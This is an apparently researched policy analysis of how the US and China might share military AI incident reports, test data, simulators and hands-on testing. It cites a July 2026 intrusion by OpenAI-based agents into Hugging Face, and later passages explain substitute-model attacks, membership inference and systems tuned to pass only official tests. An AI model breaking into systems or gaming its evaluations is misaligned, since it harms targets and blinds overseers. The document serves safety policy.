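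Governments also have to hear about incidents before they can report them. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably technical staff to run the system. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face supports his view. Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says the company traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for at least a week.

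Armies start with an advantage in reporting failures, because soldiers already report accidents up a chain of command. They may still be slow to report, because a company commander whose drone has strayed will want to find out what happened before he tells anyone, and his superiors may feel the same.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that governments need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, and that without them an endorsement by two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process". That seems to describe the result so far. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent again said that the US and China had agreed on a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that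 no public statement explained who would staff the line, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November Trump and Xi agreed that there should be "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

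### The military working group

The two armed forces hold separate talks through their Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. The two sides agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures" and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry counted this as the group's fourth meeting and spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but neither article mentions AI.

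The group's main unfinished task is a memorandum on crisis communication and accident prevention, which the Chinese summit text said the militaries would conclude "as soon as possible". Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

The memorandum seems better suited to notices about weapons than the AI channel, which came out of Bessent's meetings with Chinese trade officials. A warning about a stray drone has to reach an air-defence commander in minutes, and a finance ministry is poorly placed to send it. The memorandum would only need a clause covering uncrewed and automated weapons. The two governments should also decide which channel takes precedence, because conflicting notices about the same drone could be worse than no notice.

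The navies have something closer to the 1972 model. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), American and Chinese officers met there from 18 to 20 November under a 1998 consultative agreement. They reviewed the past year under their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and set topics for 2027. Encounters with uncrewed aircraft and boats could be added to that agenda without a new agreement.

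### A failure report taken apart

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, is a rare case of a weapon whose failures governments have written about publicly in some detail. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The British defence ministry published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in 2004. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its findings on the Patriot in 2005.

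The Tornado was descending towards its base when the battery's radar tracked it. The software compared the jet's path with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Engineers had drawn these criteria broadly to cover many types of missile, and the jet met them. The battery got no valid reply to its electronic request for identification, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The crew also lacked its usual voice and data links to headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide. Its training stressed quick reactions and trust in the system, and it fired in what it took to be self-defence.

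The Defense Science Board found similar problems across the Patriot force. The identification equipment performed badly, and the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control. The Patriot relied on rules written by engineers, not on machine learning, but a crew could just as easily trust a wrong label from a neural network.

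A report on the Tornado can be split into five fields. The grades below are rough judgements.

| Field | Tornado case | Use to a safety engineer | Use to an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A battery shot down a friendly jet near its base | Low | Low |
| Class of cause | Misclassification, failed identification, too much trust in software | Medium | Low |
| Triggering condition | A descent that meets the missile criteria, with no valid identification reply | High | High |
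| Software version | The release that the battery was running | High for other Patriot users, low for everyone else | Medium, if he knows who still runs it |
| Fix | Narrower criteria, working links, more human control | High | Medium |

An enemy learns little from a report that the event happened, because newspapers had already covered it. An engineer who knows the general type of cause, in this case misclassification, knows where to look, but most air-defence engineers already worry about misclassification.

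The triggering condition describes how to make the system fail. An engineer needs it to build a test, for example by flying a friendly aircraft down the same path with its identification equipment switched off. An enemy could use it to send cheap decoys down that path and make the battery waste its missiles. Removing the details that would help the enemy usually leaves the engineer unable to build the test.

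Disclosing the fix can also expose a weakness. If engineers narrow the software's criteria to the missiles they expect to face, an enemy with an unusual missile may guess that the software will no longer recognise it.

The published British summary states that the criteria were too broad but sensibly omits the speeds and angles needed to reproduce them. A foreign engineer can still use it to check whether his own criteria are too broad.

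The third field is harder to fill in for machine learning systems. Engineers may have 40 pictures on which the drone failed and only a theory about what they have in common. If they blame low sun but the real cause is long shadows, the report will lead the recipient to build the wrong test. Sending the pictures would avoid this, but it would also turn the report into a small test dataset, which reveals much more.

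### Five ways to make a report safer

The first safeguard, which follows from the weighing model, is to delay the report until the sharer has installed a fix on every unit. If the fix is a retrained program, testers should first check for the old fault on new pictures, because the program may have learned the particular examples without losing the general weakness.

An earlier Patriot failure shows how delay and vagueness can make a warning fail. In 1991 a small timing error in the software grew the longer a battery ran without a restart. Israel warned the Americans on 11 February, after noticing the problem after only eight hours of running. On 21 February the Army told Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but did not say how long. Four days later an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where the Patriot battery had been running for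 more than 100 hours. The corrected software arrived the next day. The Army was warning its own soldiers and had no need to hide anything from them. A warning written for a rival and kept vague on purpose will probably be less effective.

Replacing the condition with a class of cause is therefore a matter of degree:

| Wording in the report | What the recipient can do | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
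| "The program misidentified a vehicle" | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| "Lighting caused the error" | Add more lighting conditions to its tests | Guess at dawn, dusk or glare |
| "Low sun over snow caused the error" | Build the right test | Choose the season and the hour |
| "Sun below 10 degrees, snow, camera facing the sun" | Reproduce the error at once | Choose the season, hour and direction of attack |

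The second row is probably the right one before a fix, and the third after it.

A military could also hide the condition that caused a failure in a longer list. If low sun over snow confused its drone, it could recommend that everyone test ten conditions, including that one, without saying which caused the failure. The recipient can test its own drone under all ten in a few days of simulation, but an enemy may have to find out in battle which one defeats the sharer's drone. This protects the sharer less if both militaries trained their drones on similar pictures, because the recipient may then find the same fault in its own drone and guess that the sharer's has it too.

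Pooled statistics reveal less. Several armies could each report how many failures they had in each class and receive only the totals. If lighting turned out to cause 40% of recognition errors, all of them would know where to spend their testing money. But if only two armies took part, each could work out the other's count. An army that reported 5 failures and saw a total of 17 would know that its rival had 12. Even with many members, the totals would depend on how willing armies are to report failures as well as how often their weapons fail.

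Finally, a state could report only on systems it has retired. This works best for hardware, because a retired drone's successor may use software trained on the same pictures, with the same shortage of snow. A report on the old drone could then expose a weakness in the new one, so states should check what the two have in common before sharing it. Weapons also stay in service for a long time. The Patriot, which shot down those two jets in 2003, is still in use, so this rule would have kept that case secret for more than two decades.

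### What aviation's system can teach

Civil aviation has long experience of getting people to report their mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident about six weeks earlier and had told its airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976, largely in response.

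Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which runs the reporting system but doesn't regulate airlines or employ their crews. Analysts read each report and may phone the sender with questions. They then return the part of the form with the sender's name, as proof of filing, and remove identifying details from the rest. The public database gives a month instead of a date and a six-hour block instead of a time, and often replaces the airport with a code such as "ZZZ", but it keeps most of the technical account.

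If the Federal Aviation Administration later finds that the sender of a report broke a rule unintentionally, it generally waives the penalty as long as the sender reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Anonymous reporting works in aviation because there are so many pilots that an unnamed report could have come from almost any of them. When two rival armies exchange reports, the recipient knows who sent each one, so the sender would have to disguise the weapon instead, by leaving out the model, unit, place and date. Even that may fail, because if the sender has only one drone that recognises tanks, "an uncrewed aircraft misidentified a vehicle" is enough to identify it. Disguise is more realistic when a dozen countries report to one pool, though a neutral third party they all trust would have to hold the original reports.

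Armies could more directly copy the practice of protecting people who send in honest reports. An operator who expects punishment for approving a bad shot will blame something else, such as the weather, and his government will have no accurate report to share even if it wants to. Protecting honest reports inside each army would improve safety even if the armies exchanged nothing.

### Whether anyone would tell the truth

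Governments will most readily report failures that the other side has already seen, such as a drone crossing a border. If a drone nearly fires on its own troops during an exercise, other countries won't see it, and the government that owns it has good reason not to report it. Voluntary reports will therefore favor embarrassing public accidents over near misses, which are far more common and may be more useful to learn from.

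Early statements are also often wrong without anyone lying. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the Pentagon first said the airliner had been descending outside its normal corridor. The Navy's investigation found it had been climbing inside the corridor. A notice should contain only what the sender knows, plus a promise to correct any errors. "One of our drones crossed the line at 14:10 and we did not order it to" is safer than an explanation that proves wrong the following week.

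A false notice is more dangerous. A state could send a drone over the border to photograph radars and then call it a malfunction. With invented numbers, suppose that the rival thinks an accident and a deliberate flight equally likely. It expects a notice after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of deliberate flights, as cover. The notice raises its estimate of an accident from 50% to only 60%:

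0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

Now suppose both sides have agreed to ground all drones of that type for a week after any such incident. Suppose also that a government complies 90% of the time after a real accident, but only 10% of the time during a deliberate operation. A notice followed by a grounding then raises the estimated probability of an accident to 90%. The duty in the 1971 agreement to make a stray weapon harmless works similarly, because the other side can watch what happens to the weapon. But the rival would also know that those drones won't be flying that week, so a state that fears an attack may refuse to ground them.

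False failure reports seem less of a problem. An army might claim that its drones can't see in snow, hoping that the enemy will attack in a snowstorm. An enemy engineer who reads the claim will test his own drones in snow, which is worth doing even if the claim is false, but a general who plans an attack around it takes a much bigger risk. The possibility of deception may also protect honest reports slightly, since a hostile reader can't be sure they are true.

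Rivals may also use a report as propaganda. If a military gives a frank account of how its drone killed a farmer, a rival could broadcast it on state television, and foreign customers might cancel their orders. An agreement can restrict who sees the report, as the 1994 warhead agreement did, but it cannot undo a broadcast. If an accident is already public, the military does better to publish a summary itself, as Britain did with the Tornado. For other accidents, the fear of bad publicity is a strong reason to share types of cause first and individual cases later.

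Incident reporting is hardest to maintain when relations collapse. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington. The two agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made limited use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing also suspended the maritime safety talks over the visit, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Cutting contacts in protest makes it harder to explain an accident when one would be most dangerous.

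The Chinese balloon that drifted over the United States in February 2023 is an even closer parallel to a stray drone. China said it was a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. The United States didn't believe this and shot it down, and China's defence minister then refused a call from his American counterpart. American officials maintained that it was a spy balloon, but some later accepted that the wind might have carried it off its intended route, so China's explanation may have been partly true.

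If the two countries were at war, failure reports would stop, since neither would help the other repair its weapons. Notices could still matter for a few events, such as a drone straying towards nuclear forces when nobody has ordered an attack on them. Both governments would have to agree beforehand to keep a channel open for these notices, whatever else they suspend. They could borrow from the hotline between Washington and Moscow, whose operators exchange test messages every hour so that they soon notice a broken line. That hotline also began as a teleprinter rather than a telephone, and a written notice can reach the duty officer even if the minister won't take a call.

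## Test datasets and simulation environments

A failure report that includes the 40 pictures on which a drone failed is a small test dataset. A full military test set has thousands of pictures or radar signals, each labeled with what it shows and how the testers collected it. An army that receives one can run its own recognition program on it the same day, without finding a snowy test range or a captured tank. A test set would be among the most useful items a rival could share for testing, but also among the most revealing about the sender.

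### What a test set contains

MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles, is a useful example because anyone can study it. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA released it in the late 1990s. It has more than 8,000 images of vehicles and 100 of empty ground, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), at a resolution of 0.3 metres. *Energy Score-based Pseudo-Label Filtering and Adaptive Loss* (2024) lists the ten vehicle types in the usual version. Nine are Soviet designs, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks, and one is an American bulldozer. Even without the images, a reader can tell from this list whom the Pentagon had been preparing to fight and that it had obtained their equipment.

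Other parts of a test set can be just as revealing:

| Part of the set | Use to a safety engineer | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Target classes | Shows which vehicles to test for confusion | Whom the owner expects to fight, and whose vehicles it has managed to photograph |
| Sensor band and resolution | Shows whether the results apply to her own camera | How small a detail the drone can see, and what might hide a tank from it |
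| Ranges and angles | Shows where recognition starts to fail | The height and distance from which the drone attacks |
| Weather and ground | Separates errors in snow from errors in fog | Where, and in what season, the owner plans to fight |
| Labels | Lets her score her program's answers | How finely the owner's analysts can tell vehicles apart |
| Hard cases | Gives her the most useful tests | Which weaknesses the owner knows about |

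The rival can learn from the labels what the owner gets wrong as well as what it knows. If the owner has labelled one of the rival's decoys as a real tank, the rival learns that the decoy works. If the dataset includes a close-up of a launcher that has never left its base, the rival learns that someone got inside the base to photograph it.

If the owner deleted the records of weather, height and sensor before sharing the images, safety engineers would lose more than analysts. An analyst can recover much of this information from the images themselves, since shadows show how high the sun was and snow is easy to see. A safety engineer would have to relabel thousands of images before comparing conditions.

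### Training on the data

A rival's simplest use of the pictures is to train its own drone on them. How much that helps depends on how closely the pictures match what that drone's camera will record.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured this on a newer public set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A recognition program scored 96.8% on scenes like those it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. In a second experiment, he kept the number of training pictures fixed and changed the angle from which the radar looked down. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Guessing would give 2.5%. Spreading the same number of training pictures over more angles didn't help.

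An army that relied on pictures taken by another army's drones, over other ground and from other heights, would probably see a similar drop. In practice it would mix them with its own, and even a few hundred pictures of a vehicle it has never photographed could be valuable. The military gain should be largest when two rivals fly similar drones over the same border, but unfortunately that is also when their safety engineers would benefit most from each other's data.

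### Building a substitute model

A rival can also use the pictures to build a substitute for the sharer's recognition program. Anything that fools the substitute may also fool the original.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine such attacks across 181 image-recognition models. These attacks need no access to the target model, but the attacker typically trains the substitute on the same data as the target. They worked better when developers had trained both the substitute and the target to resist deception, or neither. On a standard set of small everyday pictures, attacks using undefended substitutes did 49 percentage points more damage to undefended targets than attacks using the most effective defended substitute. Against defended targets, attacks using even the least effective defended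 substitute did about 5 points more damage than those using undefended ones. A test set containing many deceptive pictures would suggest that its owner's drone has defences, and so help the rival choose a matching substitute.

Withholding the pictures may not stop this kind of attack. For *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues collected about two million pictures from the internet and built substitute models that shared no training data with their targets. Attacks using four substitutes at a time lowered the targets' accuracy by 55 to 61 percentage points. The drop was 68 to 72 points when substitutes and targets shared both training data and a list of classes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the data alone.

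Thermal pictures of tanks from 500 metres up are much scarcer than the pictures of trucks and dogs an attacker can find online, so sharing them might help an attacker more than these figures suggest. On the other hand, the experiments changed digital files, whereas an enemy would have to change a real tank, with paint or netting that works from several angles and in poor light. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also warns that researchers have no common standard for judging these attacks, so published success rates may be biased. Sharing test data can help an attacker, but a figure like 70 points is not a reliable estimate for a drone.

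### Working out what a model was trained on

Models tend to be slightly more confident about pictures they trained on than about similar new ones. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a given picture was in the training data. A rival might want to know, for instance, whether the model in the sharer's drone was trained on pictures of the rival's newest vehicle.

The attack is less effective under realistic conditions. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) gave an attacker 256 comparison models and allowed it one false alarm per thousand pictures. Against an ordinary, overconfident model, the attacker identified 10.3% of the training pictures. This fell to 2.7% when the model was trained with standard techniques to prevent memorisation, and to 0.5% when developers also started from a model already trained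 on a large general collection. This last model was also the most accurate. For a well-trained model that recognised traffic signs, the attacker's success rate was barely higher than its false-alarm rate.

Results for language models are similar. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained over 4,000 comparison models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their attack scored below 0.7 under normal training conditions. Its score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a model on each text twice instead of once. That could matter to an army with only a few dozen pictures of a rare vehicle, since it may train a model on each one many times.

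This is probably the weakest route for a rival who has only the test set, because it requires access to the model's answers, which a captured drone might provide. The rival may not need to be sure about any single picture. If it wants to know whether the drone's model was trained on any winter pictures, weak evidence from several hundred of them could add up to a fairly reliable answer.

### Reading the failure pattern

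If the sharer hands over its program's scores along with the pictures, a rival can simply look up where the program fails.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone flies in ten equally frequent conditions. It identifies vehicles correctly 98.9% of the time in nine of them and 60% of the time in fog. Its average accuracy is

(9 × 98.9 + 60) / 10 = 95.01%

A safety engineer can learn very little from the average. A drone that scored 95% in every condition would have the same average but need a different remedy. The drone in this example makes 40 of every 50 errors in fog, so she could remove most of them by grounding it in fog. She also needs the breakdown by condition to predict accuracy elsewhere. On a coast where three flights in ten meet fog, accuracy would fall to about 87%.

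An enemy can use the same line of the table to choose when to attack, as with the triggering condition in a failure report.

Publishing only averages is safer, unless the owner publishes several that together reveal the result for a single condition. For example, the owner might report an average of 95.01% for all ten conditions and, two years later in a paper on another subject, 98.9% for the nine without fog. Anyone could then calculate that the result in fog was 60%, because 10 × 95.01 − 9 × 98.9 = 60. Whoever approves the second figure therefore has to know about the first.

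A program's failure patterns can also reveal which vehicles are missing from its training data. Shaya trained a program on 40 vehicle types but gave it no pictures of ten of them from the angle he later tested. When the training and test angles were 45 degrees apart, accuracy on those ten types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the program had seen no vehicles from the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of the pictures of those ten types as a type it had seen from that angle. Shaya warns that such a gap in the data looks like confident identification rather than doubt. A safety engineer would want to know this, since the missing vehicle might be a civilian truck. But if a table showed that the program keeps naming one launcher as another, the first launcher's owner would learn that the drone can't recognise it.

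A rival can read such a table without computing power or guesswork. The failure pattern is therefore the most dangerous of the four routes. It is also the easiest to close, because the recipient can test its own drone on fog pictures without knowing how the sharer's drone did on them. A military that shares test data should normally leave out its own program's answers.

### Why a shared test wears out

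A held-out test set is kept from developers so that they can't get a good score by training on it. Once a military shares its set, the recipient's engineers can train on it, and if the set becomes public, the sharer's own contractors can too.

Experiments with language models give an idea of how much this inflates scores. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 families of new programming-like tasks and trained models in pairs, so that only one model in each pair had seen a given family. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on six tests beat one trained on a similar amount of clean data by an average of 10.8 points. On two of the tests, it even beat a model trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

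Testers can try to detect the inflation by comparing scores on the original questions with scores on reworded ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that this works for models trained on the original test but fails for models trained on a reworded version. A drone developer who trained on cropped or darkened copies of the test pictures might escape a similar check. The paper also reports that contamination rarely changes how models rank. If the same is true of drones, a buyer may still be able to use inflated scores to pick the best of five. But a commander deciding whether a drone is safe to use near a town needs its actual error rate, which an inflated score understates.

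A test can also become less reliable gradually, even if no one trains on it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that using test scores to choose between models inflated the results across 2,047 datasets, though usually by much less than training on the test did. In 2019, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* attributes the drop to years of reuse, but the researchers who rebuilt the set thought it more likely that their new pictures were slightly harder.

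A drone trained on the shared pictures of snowy tractors may well make fewer mistakes in snow, but the army can no longer use those pictures to check how well it performs. As one remedy, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes a score that counts every leaked item as a wrong answer. Between rivals, this would require each to admit which pictures it had trained on. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a second remedy for language models, which is to keep renewing the test. For a military, that means more flights over real tanks every year, and each new batch of pictures reveals what its owner has been doing since the last one.

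### Simulators

A simulator creates test conditions instead of recording them. Its four main parts differ so much in sensitivity that two militaries should discuss them separately.

The physics engine calculates how things move, how light passes through fog and how a radar pulse bounces off metal. The laws of physics are the same for both sides, so the engine reveals little about its owner. AFSIM, the US Air Force's program for simulating military missions, already separates the engine from sensitive data. According to DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, eligible users can get an unclassified framework with full source code, and classified data sets are a separate item. But the Air Force gives even the framework only to American government agencies and approved companies. It has some reason to limit access, because users compare new weapon concepts and refine tactics with the framework.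 A rival might use the engine to design better weapons even if it learned nothing about American forces.

Terrain data is harmless to share when it comes from public elevation maps. A detailed model of a real beach, with its sea walls and radar masts, suggests that someone is planning or expecting a landing there. An invented valley with realistic snow and trees would work just as well for a safety exchange.

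Militaries should not share their threat models, which describe the enemy's weapons. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, prepares digital versions of them with the Defense Intelligence Agency and the services' intelligence centres. *The Threat Data Document*, an older page from the Federation of American Scientists, explains how analysts supplied a measured or estimated value for every technical parameter of a foreign system. A threat model therefore summarises what intelligence agencies know about a weapon, in the form its owner can most easily check. For example, if a Chinese radar has a range of 215 kilometres and an American simulator gives 214, Chinese officers will start looking for a spy. If the simulator gives 150, they will know that American pilots are training against an inaccurate model, and they won't correct the error.

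The sharer also can't protect itself by passing off a crude threat model as the real one, because the recipient knows better than anyone how crude it is. In an instruction on such models, U.S. Space Force (2025) warns its analysts that versions built without validated intelligence may be inaccurate or incomplete. This is a good argument for using openly fictional threats in exchanges between rivals. Most of the accidents that rivals want to prevent, such as a drone mistaking a tractor for a tank, can be simulated without an enemy weapon.

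The exception is an accident in which two drones react to each other near a border. To simulate that, each side would have to supply a model of how its drone behaves when another comes close, which would reveal some of the more sensitive parts of its doctrine.

The scenario library sets out who is fighting whom, with how many aircraft, and in what order. A library built up over years will resemble its owner's war plans. Here too, the two sides could write new scenarios about invented countries instead.

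Some simulators make this separation easier because they are built from distinct components. Slides from NTSA (2023), a trade association for military simulation, show that the American Joint Simulation Environment has one component with an aircraft's real software, another for its weapons and a third that generates threats. A recipient should still be wary of a simulator that looks finished. The Pentagon certified this one for testing the F-35 fighter in September 2023 with 65 known deficiencies, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. A foreign army would need the list of deficiencies to know which results to distrust, but it would also learn from the list where American pilots have practised against unrealistic simulations.

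### Public data

Given these risks, a military might prefer to share data that isn't secret. Public datasets are the easiest option, and rivals already use each other's. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology built the dataset of 40 civilian vehicles that Shaya used, which they describe in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025). They built it partly because algorithms' performance on MSTAR had peaked, and they argue that success under MSTAR's ideal conditions can't show that the recognition problem is solved. So an American military dataset led to a Chinese one, which a researcher at Arizona State University then examined for faults, all without governments having to negotiate.

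MSTAR also shows that a familiar test can become misleading. After three decades it is still a key benchmark, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), and modern programs score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The program still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the patch of ground. Researchers have known about this problem since 2004. It also affects the Chinese set, on which a program got 63.3% right with the vehicles removed.

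A 99% score on MSTAR would therefore show very little about an army's drone. But the blanked-out pictures make a good joint exercise. Both sides could run the same check on public data, agree on what the result means, and then repeat it privately on their own data. Either side might discover that its drone is recognising the test range more than the tanks, and neither would have to reveal its sensors or where it plans to fight.

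### Synthetic, obsolete and jointly collected data

Synthetic images come from a simulator, so their maker can choose an imaginary camera and an imaginary coast. They are especially useful for conditions that are rare or dangerous to film. But a program may behave differently on real images, and closing this gap is still a research problem. *Soft Segmented Randomization* addresses it using SAMPLE, a public collection that pairs simulated radar images with measured ones.

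Data on obsolete or third-country equipment are recorded by real sensors in real weather. A military that shares pictures of its retired trucks reveals nothing about its current ones, though it still has to hide the characteristics of the camera. However, old equipment can return to combat. The T-62, one of the vehicles in MSTAR, entered service in the early 1960s, and Russia sent T-62s to fight in Ukraine in 2022. Pictures of a third country's tanks are worse in one respect, because two rivals would be training each other's drones to find the vehicles of a country that never agreed to it. Pictures of civilian vehicles avoid this problem, and they are also half of what engineers need to address accidents in which a drone fires on a tractor.

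The two armies could collect data jointly by sending engineers to one range with a rented camera and a dozen ordinary vehicles. They would photograph the vehicles in fog, snow and low sun, and each side would take home a full copy of the images. Neither side would use its own sensors or archives, and neither would have to wonder whether the other had doctored the files. A delegation could still hint at where it expects to operate by insisting on particular conditions, such as wet sand. The armies could avoid this by drawing the conditions at random from a published list of weather types. A worse problem is that both sides will have seen every picture, so none can serve as unseen test data unless a third party withholds part of the set.

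Joint collection costs more than the alternatives and produces less data than either army already owns. It seems the best choice for fog, snow and other conditions that impair everyone's cameras, because the data has high safety value and the images reveal nothing about either side's weapons. It can't help with faults specific to a particular drone.

### The centre that never opened

Washington and Moscow once planned a permanent exchange of far more sensitive data. In 1995 Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American nuclear launch, and its warning satellites later deteriorated further, according to the Cato Institute. On 4 June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work side by side and share what their warning systems detected. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment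 of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) calls it the first permanent joint operation of American and Russian military personnel.

The agreement, reproduced in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), shows how rivals can share data without exposing their sensors. Each side would send processed information, if possible almost at once, without saying which satellite or radar it came from. A report would give the time to the minute, the place to one minute of latitude and longitude (at most about two kilometres), the direction in whole degrees, and only a general class of missile, such as "submarine-launched". A duty officer could tell from this that a rocket was heading out to sea, but could not judge how capable the satellite was. The confidentiality rules resembled those of the 1994 warhead agreement.

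The exchange would grow in phases. In the first, each country would mainly report detected launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles and space rockets. Russia knows when it has launched a missile, so if it launched one from a submarine and received no American report, it might have found a blind spot in American detection. Rounding the numbers doesn't protect against this. The line about fog leaks information in the same way.

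None of this was ever tested, because the centre never opened. The agreement split the costs equally and forbade construction until the two sides had agreed on liability for damage. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, citing the American admiral James Ellis, lists both cost-sharing and liability as unresolved. A later study from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *Global Security Implications of Joint Missile Surveillance*, still described the centre as potentially pathbreaking but not operating. Liability later held up the renewal of warhead safety work too, so it deserves more attention than negotiators tend to give it.

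A temporary joint centre did work. In 1999 the United States and Russia feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and raise false alarms. The Pentagon planned to show Russian officers real-time missile tracks, which it had closely guarded during the Cold War, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999). FAS confirms that the centre operated over the New Year. It had one purpose and a fixed deadline, and it needed no new building in Moscow.

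Two weeks of joint photography on a test range would resemble the temporary centre more than the permanent one. The two armies could still borrow the permanent centre's reporting format, recording "fog, morning, truck" but not the exact camera settings. Before booking the range, they should settle who pays and who is liable if a falling drone damages property.

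## Hands-on access and joint testing

At the last level of sharing, a state lets a rival's experts watch its system, operate it or send it inputs. This goes further than photographing rented trucks together, which doesn't show either army the other's weapons. A state usually grants this access to convince the rival that a claim is true. If a state reports that its drone turns back when the operator recalls it, a rival that suspects a lie will want to see it happen.

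### Five forms of access

| Form, from least to most intrusive | What it can establish that a document can't | What the visitor learns besides |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration: the host picks the task and the conditions | The system can do the task at least once | Size, speed, noise, type of camera |
| Observed test: the host follows an agreed protocol while visitors count | The host really runs the test it described, and reports the score honestly | Error rates, crew skill, time between flights |
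| Test with inputs the visitor chooses | The system copes with conditions the host didn't prepare for | Some of its blind spots |
| Query access: visitors send a model many inputs and read its answers | Failures are rare across thousands of cases | A detailed map of where it fails |
| Inspection of code or weights | A particular rule is in the program | Nearly everything, in a form that is easy to copy |

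Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows why it matters who picks the test conditions. The company's cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An army could similarly tune a drone to perform well on its own test range, and visitors who saw it fly only there would be unable to tell.

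But visitors who choose the inputs can use them to spy. If they want to know how much netting hides a tank from the recognition program, they can start with a picture of a half-covered tank and, depending on the answer, try 75% or 25% next. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven pictures can locate the limit to within one percentage point. A cap of 50 queries would therefore protect very little. It would be safer to have the visitors submit 300 pictures in one batch and tell them only the total number of errors. If there are no errors, the rule of three still supports a failure rate below 1% for pictures of that kind.

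Inspecting code is convincing when a programmer wrote the rule being checked, such as a ban on firing north of a certain line. It is much less useful for the recognition program, because nobody can tell from its millions of weights how it will classify a snow-covered tractor. An attacker, however, can use those weights to calculate patterns that deceive the program. Inspecting the weights, the most intrusive form of access, may therefore expose the most to a rival while adding little that visitors couldn't learn by running the program.

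Civilian evaluators often want more access than this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard that sets open-ended queries as the minimum and access to a model's internals as the ideal. It also cites research that found queries alone insufficient for many rigorous audits. Deeper access makes sense for evaluators who want the system to work, but a rival's engineers may want it to fail.

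### Demonstrating new weapons under the Vienna Document

Besides its written questions, the Vienna Document requires that the first state to deploy a new type of major weapon, such as a tank or a combat aircraft, demonstrate it to all the other participating states within a year. The host sets the programme and its length, so this is a staged demonstration.

The timing changed after the OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 11/10*. Under the 2011 edition of the Vienna Document, states may hold the demonstration before they formally deploy the weapon, which the OSCE says lets them combine it with other events and save money. Governments that worried about the cost of these events probably didn't consider them very revealing.

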